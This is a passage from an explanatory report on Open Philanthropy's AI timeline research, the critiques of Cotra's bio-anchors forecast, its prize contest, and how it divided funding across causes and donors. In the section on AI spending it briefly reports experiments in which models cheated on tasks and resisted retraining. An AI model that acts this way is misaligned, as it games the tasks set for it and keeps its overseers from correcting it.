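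Other reasons came from watching the field. Larger models had kept improving when they might have stalled, and on some benchmarks they had progressed faster than forecasters predicted. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. One finding favored a later date. DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model implied that a model of a given size needed more data than she had thought. Cotra warned that her numbers were volatile and that social pressures could be biasing her in either direction. Most of her friends expected transformative AI soon, but a large revision would make her previous forecast look bad.

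### Objections and track record

Yudkowsky had attacked the method in 2021, arguing that a brain and an AI program use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He expected a new approach to replace the methods Cotra was extrapolating from, and he noted that her median was exactly 30 years away, as AI forecasters' estimates had habitually been. Karnofsky replied that the method gives a "soft upper bound", because if brute force becomes affordable by some date, developers will probably have succeeded by then, either that way or by a cheaper one. This reply supports the claim that transformative AI is likely this century, but it gives much less support to 2050 as a central estimate, and Cotra thought a central estimate was the most reasonable reading of the result.

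Other critics thought the forecast too early because they doubted that any amount of trial and error could produce real understanding. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), was not convinced that "true understanding" differs from very good pattern recognition. He took more seriously the possibility that developers could buy enough computation but find no practical way to give a model millions of attempts at something like scientific research. He still considered the forecasting method the best available, and thought its estimate more likely to be too late than too early.

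Cotra's forecast has so far been too conservative, mainly because it underestimated how quickly algorithms would improve. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), found that she had come close on spending and the price of computation. But she had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and the research group Epoch AI later put the gain at 200%. She had relied mostly on a single study of image recognition, adjusted its estimate downwards, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

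Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, meaning raw computation multiplied by gains in efficiency, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but the later data imply 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. In 2023, Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, with a median forecast of 2043. John Crox put the newer figures into that version in 2025 and got AGI in about 2030.

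Alexander concluded that the method was sound and that one bad input had spoiled the result. He pointed out that the strange anchors hardly matter, since the high and low ones cancel out and using only the most plausible one barely changes the date. Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner, but the new approach he predicted had not appeared. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) disputes how much credit the anchors deserve. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised Cotra's model and reached much earlier dates with it, had replaced the anchors with his own estimates of the computation needed, and estimating that is the hard part of the problem. The surviving part of Cotra's work is therefore the accounting of price, spending and efficiency, which is useful only to someone who already has a good guess of the total computation needed.

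Evidence from 2026 favours even earlier dates. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that AI had become more useful for AI research than its author had expected, and forecasts faster progress in 2026 than in 2025. However, AI has not yet made the world economy grow ten times as fast, and by that definition 2050 could still be right. One person who replied to Yudkowsky in 2025 gave a median estimate of about 2045 for that reason.

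### The AI Worldviews Contest

In March 2023 Open Philanthropy offered prizes to outsiders for essays that could change its mind. In *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) invited essays on how likely AGI is by 1 January 2043, and on how likely an existential catastrophe from humans losing control of AGI would be if it arrived by 2070. Six essays would share $225,000.

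The contest drew 135 entries, and most of the winners argued for later dates or less danger. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two first prizes of $50,000. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one for arguing that investors did not expect transformative AI soon, because interest rates were not high. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, which pushes rates up. Quintin Pope won the other for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its developers' control. Other winners argued that AI systems are unlikely to deceive their trainers, and that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe.

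Open Philanthropy called the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the best recent challenge to its view of AI, and gave the institute a separate $75,000 for it. The tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, about the risks to humanity. At least one part of the challenge has held up poorly. According to a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run would cost $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030. Cotra had predicted $1 billion by 2025.

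Yudkowsky thought it predictable that Open Philanthropy would reward people for telling it to worry less, when events were about to show that it should worry more. Schukraft had cautioned that the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a view they rejected, and that other judges might reasonably have chosen differently. He did not report that the contest had changed the organisation's forecasts or budget. Berger and Oehlsen did not report this either. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), they wrote only that the tournament paper had "strongly challenged our thinking at the time".

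### Did the research increase AI spending?

Open Philanthropy was spending heavily on AI before any of these reports existed. In March 2017, the month of Muehlhauser's post, it recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit lab. Its largest AI recommendation of 2018 was a five-year, $55 million grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In December 2022 it recommended $6.3 million over three years for the Forecasting Research Institute, and by 2025 it was running a $40 million call for proposals in technical AI safety alone. These sums give only a rough idea of the growth, because they are multi-year grants and a single call for proposals rather than annual budgets.

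Berger and Oehlsen, who led the organisation by then, explained why they wanted to do more. AI had advanced quickly, and companies had spent over $200 billion on AI data centres in 2024. Heads of leading laboratories and prominent scientists now said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. Experiments had begun to show models cheating on tasks and resisting retraining, and governments were competing over the technology. There were also more good projects to fund. On timing, Berger and Oehlsen cited the 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a public forecasting site's median forecast of June 2033 for AGI. They did not attribute the growth in funding to Cotra's, Davidson's or Carlsmith's reports.

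The reports' results are also unlikely to have changed AI funding. Cotra's 15% for 2036 and Davidson's 8% were close to the figure that had justified the spending. They gave Open Philanthropy better reasons for a belief it already held, which was part of the purpose of worldview investigations, but little reason to change its budget. Cotra's 2022 revision was a bigger change, and it partly reflected the same progress in AI that Berger and Oehlsen later cited.

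Yudkowsky thinks the research had more influence than this, and that the influence was harmful. He recalls Open Philanthropy staff telling him that Cotra's and Carlsmith's views were representative, and that MIRI should expect decisions about its funding to be based on roughly those views. Open Philanthropy has said that it has no institutional view on AI and that its staff often disagree. One person who replied to Yudkowsky wrote that most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios where AI arrives sooner and is riskier than in the reports' central estimates, because many staff thought they could do more good in those scenarios. Both accounts rely on personal recollection, and they are more about which AI projects got money than how much the cause received.

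In 2022, Cotra wrote that her revised forecast, which put transformative AI sooner, meant in theory that Open Philanthropy should move money to AI from causes such as biosecurity. In practice, she said, it made no difference to total AI spending, because the organisation had already wanted to spend more on AI than it could. It had enough money but too few people to find and assess grants. She expected the revision mainly to make her less sheepish about expressing urgency when she tried to recruit people to work on AI safety.

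## How was money divided between causes and donors, and did the shares change?

Karnofsky had planned to publish better-developed views during 2017 on which worldviews were plausible and how much money each should get. His update, which Open Philanthropy published in January 2018, is the organisation's fullest answer to Muehlhauser's questions about comparing causes and dividing money between worldviews. However, Karnofsky called it tentative and said its conclusions could easily change.

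### One measure or several buckets

What Karnofsky called the "default approach" to dividing money is to score every grant by one measure, such as lives improved per dollar, and fund the best. In his example, a funder sees a 50% chance that a chicken counts 1% as much as a human and a 50% chance that it does not count at all. The chicken's expected weight is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5%. The funder would therefore choose helping 300,000 chickens (equivalent to 1,500 humans) over helping 1,000 humans, but would choose helping the 1,000 humans over helping 100,000 chickens (equivalent to 500 humans).

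Even at a weight of 0.5%, chickens would get most of the money because helping them costs so little. In Karnofsky's hypothetical figures, a dollar spent on cage-free campaigns improves 1,000 years of chicken life, while GiveWell's top charities need $500 to improve one year of human life by the same amount. At 0.5%, the 1,000 chicken years count as five human years, so the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective as the top charities. If the funder sees only a 10% chance that chickens count, the ratio is still 500. Nearly all near-termist money, which is judged by the good it does within roughly the next 50 years, would go to animals. A funder that also applied the measure to civilisation's long-run future would probably give almost everything to long-termist causes, because future generations could be so numerous.

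Karnofsky had four reasons for resisting this. The first was that the two views of animals may have no common unit. This is the two-envelope problem, which Muehlhauser described later that year. If value is measured in chicken units instead of human ones, even a 10% chance that animals do not count favors humans in every comparison. Karnofsky found human units more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing them.

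He also thought the calculation begged the question. Some people give animals no weight because they distrust the method of guessing at moral weights and following the guesses to radical conclusions. Turning that distrust into a probability and multiplying by it assumes the distrust is mistaken.

His third reason was that concentrating the money had practical drawbacks. Few groups worked on cost-effective ways to help animals, and a funder that put everything into such a small field would have less influence on other philanthropists. It would also lose the flexibility he had valued in 2016.

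Finally, Karnofsky wanted to be able to take "outlier opportunities". Suppose Open Philanthropy could improve two million years of human life for $1 million, perhaps by funding a treatment for a rare disease. That is 1,000 times as good as GiveWell's usual charities, but at two human years per dollar it is still less than half as good as the chicken campaigns, so under the default approach Open Philanthropy would turn it down. His intuition was that a funder who finds both worldviews plausible should accept an ordinary loss by one worldview's standard when the gain by the other's is extraordinary.

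His alternative was to divide the capital into buckets, each with its own standards. A long-termist grant would have to beat the last dollar in the long-termist bucket, rather than the single "last dollar" he had tried to estimate in 2016. He considered equal buckets a blunt solution and wanted their sizes to reflect how plausible each worldview was and how much was at stake if it was right. If staff thought one worldview was 80% likely and another 20%, but the second offered grants 1,000 times as good, the second should get more than 20% of the money, though not all of it.

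Karnofsky also imagined the worldviews as people who share a budget and can make deals. Before anyone knew how dangerous the century would be, a long-termist and a near-termist might have agreed that the long-termist would get extra money if the risk of permanent collapse proved high, and the near-termist if it proved low. Each would get more money when they could do the most with it. Nobody made this deal, but a funder can honour it anyway, which Karnofsky called a "fairness agreement". He thought such agreements favoured long-termism, because the opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks looked better and more neglected than people would have guessed beforehand. A weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide what people would have guessed, and he had not settled on a method.

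### The forecasts and the grants

Karnofsky expected to recommend at least 50% of all available capital for long-termist causes. He expected about 10% to go to "straightforward charity", which he wanted partly as a costly signal of good values. His fellow board members shared the intuition, and some worried about deceiving themselves if all the money went to ambitious projects. He also expected scientific research and policy to each receive at least $50 million a year for about five years, and expected no cut to farm animal welfare funding.

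Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018* gives rounded figures for the year before these forecasts. The figures add up to about $230 million.

| Cause | Recommended in 2017 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's top charities and incubation grants | $90 million | 39% |
| Risks from advanced AI | $40 million | 17% |
| Scientific research | over $30 million | 13% |
| Criminal justice reform | $20 million | 9% |
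| Farm animal welfare | $20 million | 9% |
| Biosecurity | $15 million | 6% |
| Other catastrophic risks, mostly climate-related | $9 million | 4% |
| Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources | $7.5 million | 3% |

AI, biosecurity, other catastrophic risks and effective altruism made up about 31% of the grants, well short of the forecast 50%. This does not contradict the forecast, which covered capital that the funders might take decades to spend. Long-termist projects were generally less ready for funding, and Karnofsky was considering holding money in reserve for them. GiveWell's share was far above 10%, also because of timing. Half of the 10% was a fixed 5% of each year's giving, but GiveWell could choose when to spend the other half, and it chose a pace that would use it up in little more than five years.

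By 2023 Open Philanthropy's annual giving had passed $750 million. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger 2024) did not break the total down by cause, but two grants to charities recommended by GiveWell came to $129 million, or about 17%. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Open Philanthropy planned to roughly double these grants over the next few years, if it could find good enough projects, and to cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year. It planned to maintain or increase its giving in areas such as animal welfare, as Karnofsky had forecast. Criminal justice reform, its largest policy programme in 2017, became a separate organisation in 2021.

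Berger attributed this shift to recent events. The organisation's available assets had fallen by half during 2022 and then recovered half of the loss, so it had to raise its standard for grants. That excluded many global health grants, which had only just met the old standard, while the best grants for catastrophic risks were far above it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had also collapsed, along with its Future Fund, which Open Philanthropy had expected to give tens of billions of dollars to reduce catastrophic risks. The organisation assumes by default that halving the money in a field doubles the value of the next dollar, and its estimate of future funding had fallen by more than half. Finally, rapid progress in AI had persuaded Berger that it would be more transformative than he had thought. He did not cite research on moral weights or population ethics.

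In 2025 the organisation directed over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Technical AI safety received $157 million, up from $46 million in 2024. The planned $100 million for GiveWell was a little under 10% of the total. GiveWell's share had fallen since 2017 mainly because the organisation's other giving had grown. GiveWell's recommended charities received $87 million in 2024, almost the same as in 2017, after larger gifts in between.

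GiveWell's share stayed near 10% only briefly. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) put the commitment at a little over 10% of expected giving. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced the increase as a one-off surge. If the rest of the 2026 budget stayed as planned, GiveWell's recommendations would receive about 40% of the total, as in 2017. The true share is probably lower, because other areas are growing too.

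### The argument over animals

The 2018 buckets didn't settle how much near-termist money should go to animal welfare. In *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, Simnegar (2023) calculated that it had received an average of 17% a year and argued for raising its share to a majority over several years. Using Rethink Priorities' estimates, Simnegar estimated that cage-free campaigns were about 1,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. If new campaigns were a tenth as effective as past ones on average, they would still be about 100 times as cost-effective as those charities.

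Even if hedonism is false and pleasure and pain are only 1% of what matters in a human life, the campaigns are still about ten times as good. The same holds if a unit of human welfare counts 100 times as much as an equal unit of animal welfare. To reach equality, an opponent would have to combine views like these, for instance by dividing the campaigns' advantage by 100 for the first reason and by ten for the second. Karnofsky's worry about concentration doesn't settle the matter either, because a majority of near-termist money is much less than all the money. Simnegar pointed out that AI had received most of the long-termist money in 2017, 2019 and 2021, even though thoughtful people disagree about AI risk too.

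Emily Oehlsen, who then led the global health and animal programmes, replied that Open Philanthropy had not focused on comparing the two programmes directly. Each had its own standard for grants, and she was unsure whether Open Philanthropy should try to equalise returns across them. She estimated the gap was at most tenfold, which was within the margin of error. The best campaigns already had funding, so the next grant was about a fifth as cost-effective as the average in the analysis Simnegar used. Open Philanthropy also used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities and assumed a narrower range between good and bad lives. She noted that the 1,000-fold figure implies that giving a chicken better farm conditions for 0.85 years is worth a year of human life.

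Her reply casts doubt on the 1,000-fold figure but does less to justify the 17%. If the organisation used one measure, even a fivefold advantage would justify moving a lot of money to animals. The case for the existing split therefore depended on keeping separate buckets, the policy she was unsure about. Her moral weights also drew partly on earlier work by Muehlhauser, who had said in 2022 that his numbers were "extremely made up" and that better ones would not be hard to produce.

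Other readers asked why Open Philanthropy had paid for Rethink Priorities' research and then not used its numbers. Carl Shulman, who said he was not speaking for Open Philanthropy, replied that research can be worth paying for even if it changes budgets only slightly. He also thought the choice of method had largely determined the result in advance. Suppose there is a 1% chance that moral weight depends on the amount of computation that pleasure and pain affect, so that an elephant counts a million times as much as a fruit fly. If the fly's value is fixed at 1, that chance alone makes the elephant worth 10,000 flies. If the elephant's value is fixed at 1, there is only a 1% chance that the fly is worth almost nothing, which barely changes the fly's expected value. Shulman argued that Rethink Priorities had done the equivalent of fixing the elephant's value. Its researchers answered that larger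 brains might instead need less intense pain, because intelligence can serve some of the same functions, but they agreed to revisit the problem. Shulman still favoured giving additional money to animal welfare over the other near-termist grants, because so few donors support it.

Oehlsen said the organisation would think more about the question in 2024. Good Ventures stopped funding invertebrate welfare that year but kept the overall farm animal budget the same. In its letter for 2025, Coefficient Giving said it tried to equalise returns within causes and "sometimes across" them, and that it still had to choose between worldviews when setting budgets. The 2026 surge makes this choice more important. With $1 billion going to GiveWell, the organisation would have to give about $205 million to animals to keep them at 17% of near-termist money, before counting any other grants for people. It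 has said it is expanding all its global health and wellbeing work, but the announcements of the surge do not give a figure for farm animals.

### What happened to the questions about uncertainty

Muehlhauser had asked whether one set of principles could handle a coin toss, the consciousness of chimpanzees and a stranger who claims magic powers. Karnofsky gave a partial answer in the 2018 update. He was willing to use ordinary probabilities for the factual question of whether animals are conscious, but he preferred dividing the money into buckets to handle disagreements about morality or about how far to trust such calculations.

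Karnofsky also promised articles on population ethics (how to value bringing new people into existence) and on the possible size of future civilisation, and a study of the literature on moral uncertainty, including deals between worldviews. Population ethics mattered a great deal for the budget because he saw a better than 10% chance that he would come to value preventing extinction at least a trillion times more than he would by simply counting the lives saved today. But he was soon unsure how much progress to expect in 2018, and the worldview investigations announced in 2019 concentrated on AI timelines.

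The leadership still had not agreed on an answer years later. Oehlsen was undecided in 2023. When Coefficient Giving renewed its support for GiveWell in December 2025, Berger thought worldview diversification was an extra reason to give. Otis Reid, who runs global health and wellbeing, thought the cost-effectiveness estimates already captured the benefits.

Coefficient Giving made more progress on the narrower problem of combining estimates from people with different standards of evidence. GiveWell is more sceptical of grants for policy and research, where success is hard to predict. In 2025 the two organisations assessed samples of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants were 1.11 times GiveWell's, but for its own grants they were about three times GiveWell's. It gave both teams' views equal weight and raised its correction factor from 1.18 to 1.6. It had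 also learned that health made up 77% of the benefits of GiveWell's grants, rather than the 50% it had assumed, and it values health more highly than GiveWell does. The two changes made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better (about 1.36 × 1.06), and Coefficient Giving called the analysis a strong reason to increase its funding for them. In this case the organisation attributes a larger budget partly to research, though the research was a check on its estimates and did not resolve any question in moral philosophy.

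### From one main donor to many

In 2018 Karnofsky suggested giving more to worldviews that other philanthropists neglect. Finding other donors was a low priority for the organisation. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* describes its staff as having been, in practice, "outsourced staff for Good Ventures" for most of the organisation's history.

That changed in 2024, when outside donors supplied about 15% of the money. In 2025 they gave over $200 million, or roughly a fifth. Berger (2025) explained in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending that would let its founders give away their fortune in their lifetimes, so the staff could start serving other donors at scale. The first pooled fund, for reducing lead poisoning, began when another donor suggested it, and twelve donors committed over $125 million. On 18 November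 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that it had renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its programmes into funds that other donors could join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A later fund for vaccines against Strep A, a bacterium that kills over 600,000 people a year, had raised just over $140 million when Coefficient Giving announced it.

Tuna told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that she had always wanted to build something that could help many donors. The 2018 update supports her account, since Karnofsky gave influence on other philanthropists as one reason for not concentrating on animals. The goal was therefore old, but when to pursue it depended on Good Ventures' spending and on whether other donors were ready to join. Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 also made outside money more useful, though Berger did not give this as a reason.

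A pooled fund can ease the giver's dilemma, because donors commit money together and can see what the others are giving. Berger praised pooled funds for other reasons, such as faster decisions and shared expertise, and acknowledged that outside gifts might still only save Good Ventures money. He wrote that the organisation had no clear principles for handling this yet, beyond telling donors about the risk and any safeguards. Donors also still have an incentive to hold back. Other donors gave GiveWell $307 million in 2024, less than the $421 million it had expected, and Coefficient Giving cited the shortfall as a minor reason for giving more itself.

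Theory had more influence on the timing of the 2026 surge. Coefficient Giving expected much more money for global health in the coming years from Good Ventures and new donors. Its models suggested that funders do the most good when their combined spending is smooth over time, so those with money now should spend before those who will have it later. Good Ventures also wanted to spend faster, and rapid progress in AI was a secondary reason.

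Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) adds that the field should become less dependent on any single funder. The organisation is offering from $200,000 to over $50 million to start or expand funds run by other people, and favours those that could absorb at least $100 million from other donors. The plan depends on the value of very volatile assets, how much of that wealth is given away, and how much of the giving goes to global health. If the new donors do not appear, charities that expanded during the surge may have to shrink.
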